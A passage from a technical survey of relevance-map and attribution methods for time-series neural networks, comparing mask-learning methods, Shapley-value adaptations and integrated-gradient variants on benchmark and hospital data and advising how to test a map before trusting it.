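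Both measures depend only on the values in the mask, not on the network. A random mask of zeros and ones has zero entropy, so low entropy makes a map readable but is not evidence that the map is right. Information is infinite if any cell in the set has a value of 1, so software has to cap the values, and the resulting figures depend on the cap.

### Dynamask's results from 2021

The first tests used a formula in place of a trained network. Each series had 50 features and 50 time steps, and the output was the sum of squares of 125 known cells. When these informative cells were in five features, Dynamask had an AUR of 0.58, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for ablation, permutation, integrated gradients and Shapley value sampling. When they were in five time steps, Dynamask's AUR was 0.68. AUP was 0.99 or 1.00 for every method.

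The gap in AUR is weak evidence of which cells the methods found. This version of AUR uses cut-offs between 0 and 1, and a cell with a score of 0.3 counts as found at 30% of them, so AUR is the average score of the informative cells after the map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For a sum of squares, integrated gradients with a reference of zeros gives each informative cell its square, which is its exact contribution, and gives every other cell zero. The largest of 125 squared normal values is usually seven or eight times the average, so this exact answer gets an AUR of about 0.13. Dynamask scored higher because it pushes values towards 1.

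The search range also helped Dynamask, because it stopped at a target share of 5% and exactly 5% of the cells were informative. Crabbé and van der Schaar justify the limit by showing that the error stops falling near 5%, which a user could check without knowing the true share.

A harder test used a recurrent network trained on a two-state version of the hidden-state series from FIT's tests, with 200 time steps and three features. Dynamask had an AUP of 0.88 and an AUR of 0.70, against 0.56 and 0.78 for integrated gradients. The area under the ordinary precision-recall curve depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it is fairer to methods that don't produce near-binary scores. Dynamask still led on this measure, but by a smaller margin than on AUP, 0.85 to 0.79.

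On MIMIC-III, replacing the readings that Dynamask ranked highest with each patient's average over time changed the predictions more than replacing the top-ranked readings from any other method. But the authors had fitted these masks with the deletion variant and a moving average wide enough to cover the whole record, which in effect optimized the masks for the same replacement that the test used.

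### Extremal Mask and learned replacements

Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, argues that replacing values with local averages works better for photographs than for series with long-range patterns. The paper's example is a series with regular spikes and one larger spike at the end. Blurring a regular spike flattens it, and the network's output may change because the pattern is missing a spike. It would be better to replace the spike with another regular one.

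The paper's method, Extremal Mask, has a second network $g$ learn the replacements while gradient descent fits the mask:

$$x^{M}_{i,t}=m_{i,t}\,x_{i,t}+(1-m_{i,t})\,g(X)_{i,t}$$

$$L=\lambda_1\sum|m_{i,t}|+\lambda_2\sum|g(X)_{i,t}|+L_{\text{error}}$$

Without the penalty in the middle term, $g$ could copy the input. The mask could then be zero everywhere without changing the prediction, which would imply that no reading mattered. The penalty pulls replacements towards zero, the average of a standardised feature, unless another value helps to preserve the prediction.

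This penalty strongly affected the results in Enguehard's test on the two-state series. With $\lambda_1=1$, lowering $\lambda_2$ from 1 to 0.1 cut AUR from 0.75 to 0.08. The mask identified almost none of the important inputs, presumably because the replacements already contained the information the network needed.

Even with the penalty, $g$ takes the whole series as input, including the cells it replaces. If one abnormal potassium result determines the prediction, $g$ could write an equally abnormal value into another hidden cell, and the mask would then leave out a reading that the network had used. One check is to apply the finished mask with replacements that cannot depend on the hidden readings, such as training averages, and see whether the prediction holds.

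The learned replacements also explain less of the improvement than the title suggests. In one MIMIC-III test, Enguehard replaced the top 20% of cells with zeros and measured the proportion of patients whose predicted outcome changed. It was 2.5% for Dynamask and 5.7% for Extremal Mask. A version of Extremal Mask that learned only the mask and used zeros as replacements reached 4.9%, so about three quarters of the gain came without learned replacements. Enguehard suggests that many hospital readings hardly vary over time, which makes a patient's own average, as used in Dynamask, a poor way to hide them.

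On the two-state series, Extremal Mask had an AUP of 0.885 and an AUR of 0.781. Comparing these figures with earlier ones is difficult, because the same methods get very different scores in different papers:

| Paper | Dynamask, AUP / AUR | Integrated gradients, AUP / AUR |
|---|---|---|
| Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021 | 0.88 / 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.78 |
| Enguehard, 2023 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
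| ContraLSP, 2024 | 0.36 / 0.79 | 0.93 / 0.34 |

Enguehard attributes some of the differences to faults in Dynamask's original code. The third paper, which introduced the next method, may also have used different settings. Dynamask ranked as the most precise method in 2021 and the least precise in 2024, so its AUP on this test is weak evidence for or against the method.

### ContraLSP and contrastive replacements

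Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* that replacements near zero can be unrealistic, while blurred ones stay so close to the original that they leak the class. Their method, ContraLSP, replaces hidden readings with values that resemble those of a different kind of patient.

The method sorts the replacement series into two clusters by similarity and trains the replacement network to move each series towards the other cluster and away from its own. Hiding an important reading then supplies evidence for a different outcome, so training strongly favours a mask that keeps it. However, the clustering uses no class labels, so the other cluster need not be the other class. The paper acknowledges that the contrast may be too weak for this reason.

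ContraLSP also changes the size penalty. Each mask value is a noisy gate,

$$m_{i,t}=\min\big(1,\max(0,\mu'_{i,t}+\varepsilon_{i,t})\big),\qquad \varepsilon_{i,t}\sim\mathcal N(0,\delta^2)$$

and the penalty is the expected number of gates above zero:

$$\sum_{i,t}\left[\frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mu'_{i,t}}{\sqrt2\,\delta}\right)\right]$$

Ten cells at 0.5 have the same sum as five cells at 1, but twice as many open gates. Penalising the number of open gates therefore favours a few cells near 1 over many with intermediate values. "Locally sparse" means that each series has its own set of gates, so different patients can have different important readings. Another small network, the trend function, smooths the gates over time while keeping them close to 0 or 1.

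On the sum-of-squares test with few informative time steps, ContraLSP had an AUR of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for Extremal Mask and 0.67 for Dynamask. When the data mixed two groups of series with different informative cells, the AURs were 0.94, 0.83 and 0.51, respectively. On MIMIC-III, replacing the top 20% of cells chosen by ContraLSP with zeros changed 7.2% of predicted outcomes, compared with 5.7% for Extremal Mask.

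Contrastive training seems to contribute little on the simulated data. On the two-state series, AUP was 0.90 for the full method, 0.88 without contrastive training and 0.77 without the trend function. On a second simulated dataset, the scores were 0.98, 0.97 and 0.92. Most of the benefit came from the trend function's smoothing, which helps when the important feature stays the same for many steps in a row.

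### CGS-Mask and readability

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *CGS-Mask* that maps of decimal scores are hard to read. Their masks consist of strips, each covering one feature over several consecutive time steps, and every cell is either 0 or 1. A 1 marks a cell that the method replaces, the reverse of Dynamask's rule. It still means "important", because the method tries to change the prediction as much as possible.

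A yes-or-no mask has no gradient, so the method uses a genetic search. It places 100 random masks on a 10-by-10 grid and scores each one by how much it changes the prediction. It then alters the masks by combining a mask's strips with those of a better-scoring neighbour, replacing a strip with a new one, or sliding a strip along the time axis. The scoring and changes repeat for 100 to 500 generations. The search needs only the network's outputs, whereas Dynamask also needs gradients.

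On the sum-of-squares tests, CGS-Mask had AURs of 0.81 and 0.82, compared with 0.58 and 0.63 for Dynamask. With strips of length one it still reached 0.75 and 0.76, so most of the lead did not depend on the strips. Lu and colleagues also used strip settings close to the true signal, with 25 strips of three to five time steps when the signal occupied five steps in each of 25 features. On MIMIC-III, where the right cells are unknown, the change in prediction was 0.084 for CGS-Mask and 0.072 for Dynamask.

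The paper is unusual in testing whether people can read the maps. Of 254 participants aged 5 to 83, 168 ranked CGS-Mask first among six methods for telling important regions from unimportant ones. Among 54 people with medical backgrounds, 43% preferred CGS-Mask, still the largest share for any method. In a timed task, people had to find the feature with the highest total score, which is easier when they can count ones instead of adding decimals. They took 6 seconds and got 85% right with a yes-or-no mask, compared with 19 seconds and 41% for masks with decimals. The study shows that strips are quicker to read, but it doesn't show that the masks are correct.

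### One explainer for many predictions

All the methods so far run a new optimisation for every prediction. TimeX, which Queen and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead trains an explainer network on many series. After training, the explainer returns the mask for a new series in one pass.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *TimeX++* how TimeX deals with unrealistic masked inputs. TimeX makes a copy of the classifier and trains it to give the original's predictions when it reads masked series. This requires access to the classifier's weights and structure. It can also lead to what they call signalling. For example, if the explainer keeps the 1 a.m. reading for patients who will die and the 2 a.m. reading for those who will survive, the copy can learn to predict the outcome from which reading was kept. The masks then preserve the prediction perfectly but explain nothing. The original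 classifier would not make predictions this way, because it never learned to link the choice of reading to the outcome.

TimeX++ goes back to the original classifier. Its explainer, a transformer, gives each cell a probability $\pi_{i,t}$ of being kept and turns the probabilities into a mask of zeros and ones. A second network receives the series and the mask and produces a complete, realistic series for the classifier to read. Training minimises

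$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\alpha L_{\text{mask}}+\beta\,(L_{\text{dist}}+L_{\text{ref}})$$

The label term compares the classifier's predictions for the original and generated series. The distribution term keeps the generated series similar to real data. The reference term keeps them close to a version of the input in which random draws replace the hidden cells. The mask term includes a penalty on jumps over time and

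$$\sum_{i,t}\left[\pi_{i,t}\ln\frac{\pi_{i,t}}{r}+(1-\pi_{i,t})\ln\frac{1-\pi_{i,t}}{1-r}\right]$$

which pulls every probability towards $r$. The paper presents this as a way to get small, definite masks, but sets $r=0.5$. At that setting the penalty is zero when every probability is one half and largest when the probabilities are 0 or 1. It therefore works against definite masks, and any sparsity has to come from the other terms.

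The tests used transformer classifiers. The scores below are areas under the ordinary precision-recall curve.

| Data | Integrated gradients | Dynamask | TimeX | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqComb-MV, four features | 0.330 | 0.314 | 0.688 | 0.759 |
| LowVar, two features | 0.869 | 0.139 | 0.867 | 0.947 |
| Electrocardiograms, one feature | 0.418 | 0.328 | 0.472 | 0.660 |

TimeX++ also led on two simulated datasets with a single feature. The multivariate result on SeqComb-MV is the most relevant here, since both trained explainers scored more than twice as high as integrated gradients. The name LowVar suggests that the signal in that dataset is a stretch with little variation. If so, Dynamask's very poor result there fits the problem with steady readings, because blurring such a stretch barely changes it.

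The electrocardiogram result is less convincing. The right answer was the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat where doctors look for these arrhythmias. When Liu, Wang and colleagues removed the label term, the score fell only from 0.660 to 0.621, still well above TimeX, even though none of the remaining terms involves the classifier. Taken at face value, a mask learned without the classifier's predictions found the spikes almost as well, so this test cannot show that TimeX++ explains the classifier.

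Removing the reference term lowered the score far more, to 0.152. The generating network receives the hidden readings as well as the kept ones, so without the reference term it can restore whatever the classifier needs, just as Extremal Mask's replacement network can copy the input.

On real data with no known answer, the authors replaced the top 10% of cells and measured how well the classifier then performed. TimeX++ had the best average ranks across five datasets and two kinds of replacement. The individual figures need some caution because two pairs of entries for different datasets match to four decimals in both the mean and the spread, which suggests copying errors.

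### Work from 2026

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* extends TimeX++ to counterfactuals, altered series that get a different prediction. The new version changes only the cells inside the mask, which directly tests whether those cells can switch the prediction to a chosen class. On electrocardiograms, the masks covered 8% of the cells, and the prediction switched for 85% of the series. CoMTE, which substitutes stretches from real series of another class, always succeeded but altered nearly every cell. The extension's counterfactuals were farther from the original series, at a distance of 0.77 compared with 0.38 for CoMTE. A large enough change can switch the prediction even in cells that don't normally affect it, so success doesn't prove that the original prediction depended on the masked cells.

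The paper's attribution scores are the 2024 scores, rounded, so they add no new evidence for TimeX++. An outside comparison in *TimeSAE* finds little difference between the two trained explainers, TimeX and TimeX++. On energy data, for example, the KL divergence between the explanations and real series was 0.463 for TimeX++ and 0.471 for TimeX, each with a spread of about 0.03. *TimeSAE* reports that its own method beats both.

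### The target share as a threshold

Dynamask's target share $a$ works like TSR's quantile threshold, except that it fixes the number of cells instead of the number of time steps. With $a=0.1$ and a hospital table of 48 hours and 31 features, the mask keeps about 149 cells even if the prediction depended on a single reading, so the other cells may be there only to fill the quota. CGS-Mask sets a similar quota through the number and length of its strips, and its 35 strips also covered 149 cells.

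Extremal Mask limits how many cells it keeps with a sparsity weight, $\lambda_1$, rather than a quota. For a yes-or-no mask, keeping a cell lowers the total loss only if hiding it would raise the rest of the loss by more than $\lambda_1$. The number of cells kept can therefore differ between patients, but a suitable $\lambda_1$ depends on the scale of the loss, just as a suitable raw cut-off for TSR depends on the scale of the output. On the two-state series, a weight of 0.1 kept too many cells (AUP 0.63, AUR 0.83), and a weight of 10 gave low precision and recall (0.30 and 0.16). Enguehard's setting of 1 worked best there, but another network may need a different value.

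Dynamask can also look for the smallest share of cells that keeps the error below a tolerance. The number of cells can then vary, and most users will find a tolerance easier to justify than a share. For classifiers, the tolerance is better measured as an increase over the error of a mask that hides nothing. The paper's two-state experiment instead sets it at 0.9 times that error. No mask can meet this tolerance, because cross-entropy is lowest when nothing is hidden.

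Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest raising $a$ gradually to see features appear in order of importance. But fitting each mask separately may not produce such an order. In the six-cell example, the best pair is oxygen at hours 1 and 2. The best three are oxygen at hour 2 and blood pressure at hours 2 and 3, which predict 2.5, so oxygen at hour 1 drops out when the mask grows from two cells to three.

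### The cost of fitting and the cost of training

One Dynamask fit for a hospital patient takes 1,000 gradient steps, which took 3.6 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics processor. At that rate, maps for 100,000 patients would take about four days. Searching for the right share takes longer because each share tried needs its own mask. Fitting masks at 11 shares took 50 seconds per series on the two-state data. CGS-Mask ran the network roughly 10,000 times per hospital patient, which took 5.3 seconds on a laptop.

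Extremal Mask and ContraLSP also train a replacement network. Several series can share this network, but each series has its own mask values, so a new patient requires fitting a new mask.

TimeX and TimeX++ do nearly all their computation before the first explanation. Dynamask takes 3.6 seconds per patient, so it would take about 1,000 patients to make up for each hour of training. A hospital that explains every prediction would soon save time overall, but a researcher studying a few dozen cases would not. Retraining the classifier adds to the time to make up, because the explainer then needs training again.

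A trained explainer may also give a plausible mask that doesn't preserve the prediction when a patient is unlike those in the training data, because it applies what it learned from other patients without checking the result. Dynamask avoids this by repeatedly adjusting each mask to reduce the error on the prediction being explained. Running the classifier once more on the masked series would catch many of the trained explainer's failures with very little extra computation, and the user can fit a separate mask for each of those cases.

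Mask-learning methods ranked low on the recent forecasting models in Islam and Fox's comparison, and speed matters less if their maps are poor. Most of the favourable results above come from the papers that introduced each method.

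## Shapley values and integration paths adapted to time

Learned masks show which readings a prediction depends on, but their scores have no sign and do not add up to the prediction. Shapley values and integrated gradients provide signed scores that do add up, and researchers have adapted both methods to time series. The adaptations change what counts as a single input, or which altered series the method feeds to the network to compute the scores.

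### A Shapley value for two readings

Suppose a network predicts a 70% risk of death for a patient with low oxygen and low blood pressure. With average values in place of both readings, it predicts 10%. Restoring only the oxygen reading gives 30%, and restoring only blood pressure gives 20%. The Shapley value averages what each reading adds over both orders of restoring them, here in percentage points:

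| Order | Oxygen adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen first | 20 | 40 |
| Blood pressure first | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

The two averages sum to 60 points, the full rise from 10% to 70%. The readings add 20 and 10 points by themselves. The other 30 appear only when both readings are present, so the Shapley value splits them equally. Ablation would give 50 and 40, which counts the 30 points twice.

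For $M$ inputs, called players, let $v(S)$ be the network's output when only the players in $S$ keep their real values. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the players in $S$ come before $i$. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) lists four conditions that only this formula meets. The scores add up to the outcome, identical players get equal scores, a player that never changes the outcome gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game.

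### Features, time steps or cells as players

The formula needs the output for every combination of players. For a record of four features over 48 hours, the number of combinations depends on what counts as a player:

| Players | Number of players | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 4 | 16 |
| Time steps | 48 | $2.8\times10^{14}$ |
| Cells | 192 | $6.3\times10^{57}$ |

At a million runs per second, the exact calculation would take almost nine years for the time steps, and no computer could finish it for the cells. Methods that score time steps or cells therefore have to sample combinations or merge players.

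The choice of players also changes the scores. Suppose an alarm sounds only if heart rate is high at both 2 and 3 a.m. and oxygen is low at 3 a.m. With cells as players, each of the three readings gets one third of the credit, so heart rate gets two thirds in total. With features as players, heart rate and oxygen get one half each. Adding up cell scores over time therefore does not give the feature scores.

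Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026), in *MotionBench-XAI*, compared different players on simulated data for which they could calculate Shapley values exactly or almost exactly. They concluded that the choice of players matters more than the choice of replacement values. Their clearest case is a simulated walking motion, in which the time windows all contain much the same information. When a trained generator filled in the hidden values, the error (one minus the correlation with the reference Shapley values) was 0.87 with time windows as players and 0.22 with body joints. A generator can rebuild a hidden window of a repeating motion from the visible ones, so all the windows should get nearly the same score, which leaves little to rank. But when the replacements came from other sequences, the error was 0.16 with either kind of player, so the players and the replacement values have to be chosen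 together.

The replacement values determine which scores are correct. On one dataset, masking with zeros had an error of 0.00 against the exact Shapley values for independent replacements, but 0.25 against those for replacements that depend on the visible readings. Papillon and colleagues attribute the difference to the two sets of Shapley values measuring different things about the same model.

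*GroupSegment-SHAP* is designed to keep together the credit for a pattern that involves several features over a stretch of time, which is scattered when single cells are the players. It groups statistically dependent features, splits each group's history where its distribution changes, and treats each resulting block as a player. This keeps a joint pattern together if the blocks match what the network uses, but the method finds the blocks from the data alone. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, one feature carried a signal centred on time step 9 and another carried a signal centred on time step 17. The block scores were centred on 13.0 and 11.5, and the single-cell scores on 9.4 and 16.4. Each signal was confined to one feature, so the test suited single cells.

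### TimeSHAP and the grouping of old events

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains a recurrent network trained to detect account takeover, a fraud in which a thief gains access to someone's bank account. Each time step is an event, which can be a login, a transaction or a change to the account's settings. TimeSHAP computes Shapley values for events and features separately, by replacing whole events, or whole features over the full history, with training averages.

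It estimates them by linear regression. Each sampled combination supplies a row of ones and zeros, showing which players kept their real values, along with the network's output. A combination with $s$ of the $m$ players present gets the weight

$$\frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{s}\,s\,(m-s)}$$

With these weights, the regression coefficients are the Shapley values if every combination is included, and estimates of them otherwise.

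Half of the customers' histories had at least 139 events, and 32,000 sampled combinations cover almost none of the $2^{139}$ possible ones. TimeSHAP therefore merges old events into one player. It first treats the newest event and everything before it as two players and calculates their exact Shapley values from four combinations. It then moves the boundary back one event at a time until the absolute Shapley value of the older part falls below a tolerance.

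With a tolerance of 0.025, the median number of players fell from 138.5 to 14, and the share of histories short enough for an exact calculation rose from 10% to 58%. Over ten repeated runs, the standard deviation of the event scores fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean, so the scores still varied between runs by about as much as their average size.

The stopping rule can also hide important events. If one old event raises the fraud score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, their combined attribution may be close to zero, and TimeSHAP will merge them. A user can guard against this by moving the boundary further back and checking whether the older part's attribution stays small.

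To score cells, TimeSHAP first picks the events and features with large scores, then individually scores only the cells where they cross. In the paper's illustration, it picks two events and three features from a table of 60 events and 10 features, so six cells get their own scores. The remaining cells of each selected event and feature form five groups, one per event or feature. The old events form another group, and all other cells form one more. This leaves 13 players instead of 600.

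In one alert with a fraud score of 0.84, a change to the account's settings four events earlier contributed 0.48, and the transaction just before the current one contributed 0.24. The current transaction contributed only 0.001, because the network had already detected the takeover. Across all alerts, the newest event accounted for 41% of the score on average. The customer's age also had high attribution scores, and a later audit found that the network raised more false alarms for older customers.

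Filling in training averages can create histories that never occur, and the scores then depend on how the network handles them. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* tested TimeSHAP on the earlier pair of models, which always make the same forecast because one reading is an exact multiple of the other. The first reading got 0.00 under one model and 0.11 under the other. ShapTime, another Shapley method, gave it 1.27 even under the model that ignores it, which breaks the rule that an unused player gets zero.

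### TempShap and the effect on forecasting error

TempShap, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses single cells as players. It measures a combination by how wrong the forecast is, with $y$ as the value that later occurred and $\hat y_S$ as the forecast when only the cells in $S$ keep their real values:

$$v(S)=-(y-\hat y_S)^2$$

Suppose two readings add 2 and 1 to a forecast that starts at 0. If the true value is 3, the readings score $+6$ and $+3$, which add up to the fall in squared error from 9 to 0. If the true value is 1, the same readings score $-2$ and $-1$, because together they push the forecast too high. The sign shows whether a reading helped, and nobody can compute the score until the outcome is known. A user who wants to know why the forecast is 3 can use the forecast itself as $v(S)$, which the paper tests as a variant.

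One of the datasets, on weather in Jena, has 24 time steps and 14 features, so its 336 cells can be masked in $2^{336}$ combinations. TempShap instead samples random orders, restores the cells of a fully masked series one at a time in each order, and then repeats this in reverse order. Within each pair of orders, each of two cells comes before the other once, so their interaction is split equally with no sampling error. Sampling error comes only from interactions among three or more cells. Each order takes 337 model runs on the Jena data, so the paper's default of 32 pairs takes about 21,600 runs per series. Each run returns the whole forecast, so the same runs can be used to explain every forecast hour.

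Zhao and colleagues checked the method in three ways:

- **Planted structure.** In simulated data with eight features, one feature mattered only around time step 9.5 and another only around 17.5. The scores were centred on 9.7 and 17.0, and these two features ranked highest.
- **An exact small game.** With six time steps and two features, there are only 4,096 combinations. The sampled scores were centred on the same time step as the exact ones (2.54), and their rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91.
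- **A linear forecaster.** For DLinear, the exact score of a cell is its weight times its distance from the average. The sampled scores matched these values perfectly on three real datasets.

The check on DLinear used the forecast as $v(S)$. In a linear model, each cell then adds the same amount in every order, so the match shows that the code is right but provides little information about sampling. With forecasting error as $v(S)$, one pair of orders still gave DLinear's scores exactly, whereas two unrelated orders had relative errors of 0.30 to 0.67. After 32 pairs, the error was at most 0.05 for five of the six nonlinear models, but 0.36 for a transformer trained on exchange rates, so its scores for single cells are unreliable.

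To test how the methods handle redundancy, the researchers simulated two features that were noisy copies of the same signal. They compared the pair's total score with its joint value, which is the increase in error when both features are hidden. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, TempShap gave the pair 104% of its joint value, and masking one cell at a time gave it 50%. At a correlation of 0.20, the methods gave 72% and 84%, but results varied too much between runs to tell them apart. When whole features were the players instead, exact Shapley values gave the highly correlated pair 347% of its joint value, probably in part because hiding one copy's whole history creates a very unusual series.

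TempShap's advantage in deletion tests is less secure. When averages replaced the deleted cells, its ranking beat one-at-a-time masking in 26 of 27 runs and PAX-TS, which perturbs single cells by different amounts, in 24. When the replacements were predicted from the remaining readings, it beat one-at-a-time masking in only 11 runs and PAX-TS in only 3. The result with averages reflects how the deleted cells were replaced as well as the quality of the ranking.

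### The straight path from the reference to the series

*What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026) identifies integrated gradients with the Aumann–Shapley allocation, which extends the Shapley value to quantities that can be divided. We can see the connection by cutting each reading's distance from the reference into thousands of small steps and taking the steps of all the readings in random order. The readings then move towards their real values almost in parallel, along the straight line that integrated gradients uses.

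Jang and colleagues have two objections to this line. With a reference of zeros, it scales every cell by the same factor, so the readings keep their proportions to each other. If a patient's heart rate is 130 beats per minute at one hour and 126 at the next, and the training average of 85 is the standardised zero, the rates halfway along the line are 107.5 and 105.5. The line never includes a patient with a rate of 130 followed by a normal rate, so it cannot show how the network reacts when the proportions change.

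They also object that the network may not have been trained on such scaled-down series, which would make its gradients there unreliable. Whether this is a problem depends on the data. Heart rates of 107.5 and 105.5 are plausible, but if the reference is zero beats, the line starts with implausibly low rates. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a severe case in language models, where gradients were largest near the reference and dominated the total. At intermediate points, words such as "and" often got the highest scores.

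### TIMING

TIMING, the method of Jang and colleagues, keeps parts of the real series in place along the path. It works as follows.

1. Choose a mask $M$ of zeros and ones. Cells with a 1 move from zero to their real values, and cells with a 0 keep their real values throughout.
2. Average the gradient of a moving cell along this partly fixed path and multiply by its value:

$$R_{i,t}(X,M)=x_{i,t}\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(\alpha\,M\odot X+(1-M)\odot X\big)}{\partial x_{i,t}}\,d\alpha$$

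where $\odot$ multiplies the tables cell by cell.

3. Repeat with random masks, and average each cell's score over the masks in which it moves.
4. Draw the fixed cells as segments, each covering one feature over several consecutive time steps, so that short pieces of the real history stay intact. For the hospital data, the paper uses 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours.

TIMING draws a new mask at each point along the integration path, so it needs no more gradients than ordinary integrated gradients. Running integrated gradients separately for every mask would be slow. On the hospital data, TIMING took 0.04 seconds per patient.

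Like integrated gradients, TIMING produces signed scores and satisfies two formal properties. First, if the series differs from the reference in only one cell and the output changes, that cell gets a nonzero score. Second, if two networks always give the same outputs, TIMING assigns the same scores for both.

Fixing some cells along the integration path loses completeness, meaning that the scores no longer sum to the change in output. For the output $\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$, integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives each input $\tfrac12$. If $x_2$ is fixed at 1, moving $x_1$ doesn't change the output, so $x_1$ scores 0. If $x_2$ is fixed half the time, $x_1$ therefore averages $\tfrac14$. By symmetry $x_2$ does too, and the total is $\tfrac12$ although the output rose by 1. For the product $x_1x_2$, the same calculation gives each input $\tfrac34$, for a total of $\tfrac32$. Fixing cells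 thus reduces the credit for redundant readings and increases it for readings that affect the output only together.

The table shows results on six real datasets. The measure removes the top-scored tenth of the cells one by one and adds up the changes in the prediction, so higher is better. The mask-learning column gives the best result from Extremal Mask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ on each dataset.

| Data | Features | Best mask-learning method | Integrated gradients | TIMING |
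|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care (MIMIC-III) | 32 | 0.305 | 0.549 | 0.597 |
| Physical activity | 17 | 0.380 | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| Boiler faults | 20 | 0.496 | 0.752 | 1.578 |
| Epilepsy | 1 | 0.032 | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Semiconductor wafers | 1 | 0.202 | 0.500 | 0.674 |
| Freezers | 1 | 0.216 | 0.405 | 0.409 |

TIMING came first on all six datasets, but its gains are large only on boilers and wafers. On the hospital data, the standard errors are nearly 0.04, almost as large as the improvement. Those figures also come from replacing removed readings with zeros, which matches the reference on TIMING's path. When averages replaced the readings instead, TIMING scored 0.250 on the hospital data, the same as Gradient SHAP and barely above integrated gradients at 0.243.

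Fixing segments accounts for part of TIMING's small gain over integrated gradients. In a test that removed 50 cells per patient, integrated gradients scored 0.342, fixing single cells at random raised this to at most 0.354, and fixing segments raised it to 0.366. On simulated series with a planted signal, TIMING had an AUP of 0.926 and an AUR of 0.434, almost the same as integrated gradients (0.918 and 0.433). ContraLSP reached 0.970 and 0.851, although this kind of AUR tends to be higher for masks with values close to 1. Ordinary integrated gradients is therefore a strong choice on these data, and TIMING is a refinement that adds little computation and is worth trying when the total attribution does not need to match the prediction.

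### Scoring frequencies instead of time steps

In some series, a single time step means little on its own. A wrist sensor measures the pulse by shining light into the skin, and a network can estimate heart rate from how fast the signal oscillates. An attribution map that highlights separate points on the wave does not show which oscillation the network used.

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, score the parts of a decomposition instead. The user chooses a reversible transform $T$, such as the Fourier transform, which rewrites a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies. If $z=T(X)$ is the rewritten series and $\bar z$ the rewritten reference, the score of part $k$ is

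$$R_k=(z_k-\bar z_k)\int_0^1\frac{\partial\,S_c\big(T^{-1}(\bar z+\alpha(z-\bar z))\big)}{\partial z_k}\,d\alpha$$

At each point on the path, the method turns the parts back into an ordinary series, runs the unchanged network on it and computes the gradient for each part. Fourier components are complex numbers, which record the size and timing of a wave, so the paper extends the formula to complex numbers, and the scores remain complete.

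A straight path between the Fourier transforms of two series is also a straight path between the series themselves. The network therefore receives the same series as in ordinary integrated gradients, and only how credit is divided changes. Jang and colleagues' objections to the path also apply here.

The heart-rate network shows the benefit. A clean pulse signal has a strong wave at the heart rate and a weaker one at twice that rate, and arm movements add other waves. In a sample where the network's error was less than one beat per minute, the map highlighted the two heart waves. In another, where the error was 27 beats per minute, it highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. A user who knows the true heart rate can see from the map that the network relied on the wrong wave.

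Kechris and colleagues also deleted the top 3% of frequencies, which moved the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average. Deleting random frequencies moved it by 9, so the method found frequencies that mattered. Deleting the top 3% of time points moved it by only 10. That comparison is uneven, because deleting a frequency removes a wave from the whole recording, while deleting a few time points leaves most of the wave intact.

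A frequency score covers the entire recording, so it cannot show when the oscillation mattered. Other transforms split the recording into short windows first, or separate a slow trend from a seasonal cycle. The user has to choose a transform that suits the problem, and according to the paper, a poor choice can give a clean-looking but misleading map.

### Reading signed sums and unsigned products

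The methods differ in what their scores mean:

| Method | A positive score means | The scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, TimeSHAP | the input raised the prediction | the change from the reference prediction |
| TempShap | the reading made the forecast more accurate | the fall in squared error |
| TIMING | the reading raised the prediction, on average over partly fixed paths | no fixed total |
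| Cross-Domain Integrated Gradients | the frequency or other part raised the prediction | the change from the reference prediction |
| Temporal Saliency Rescaling | masking the reading and its time step changed the map | no fixed total |

In the six-cell linear model used earlier, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give oxygen +0.1, +2.0 and −0.2 over three hours, and blood pressure −0.1, −0.5 and +1.0. A user can add these scores by feature or by hour. Oxygen raised the prediction by 1.9 and blood pressure by 0.4, and the two readings at hour 2 together raised it by 1.5. Because the scores are in the units of the prediction, the user can also compare them between patients, as long as the reference is the same. The sums can hide contributions that cancel, as the two at hour 1 do.

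TSR's unsigned products are useful mainly for ranking cells within one record. The ranking can help someone decide which part of a long record to inspect, but a doctor who wants to know whether a reading was reassuring needs a signed score.

Signed scores are easy to misread as predictions of what would happen if a reading changed. In the two-reading example at the start of this section, oxygen has a Shapley value of 35 points, but replacing the low oxygen reading with an average one lowers the predicted risk by 50 points, from 70% to 20%. To find the effect of such a change, the user can change the reading and run the network again.

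## Testing a relevance map before relying on it

Scores can add up to the prediction and still be high for the wrong readings, so a map needs separate tests. A sensible order is to try the method on a task with a known answer, compare its map with random scores, see how the prediction changes when the top-scored cells are masked and then when all the others are, and repeat these masking tests with another masking value and seed.

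### A task with a known answer

The user plants a signal in artificial series, trains a network of the same kind as the real one, and checks whether the method finds the planted cells. For hospital data, the user can keep real patients' readings and invent the outcome, for example "oxygen fell below 90% within three hours of a drop in blood pressure". The readings keep their natural correlations, unlike the independent features in the 2020 benchmark, and the user still knows which cells decide the label. The network has to learn the invented rule well, and the test should use the base method, masking value and threshold planned for the real map.

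The planted signal should be modelled on what the real network has to detect, not on the method under test. *GroupSegment-SHAP*, which scores blocks of related features over stretches of time, includes a synthetic test whose patterns have the same block structure. Its authors concede that this may favour their method.

### Random scores

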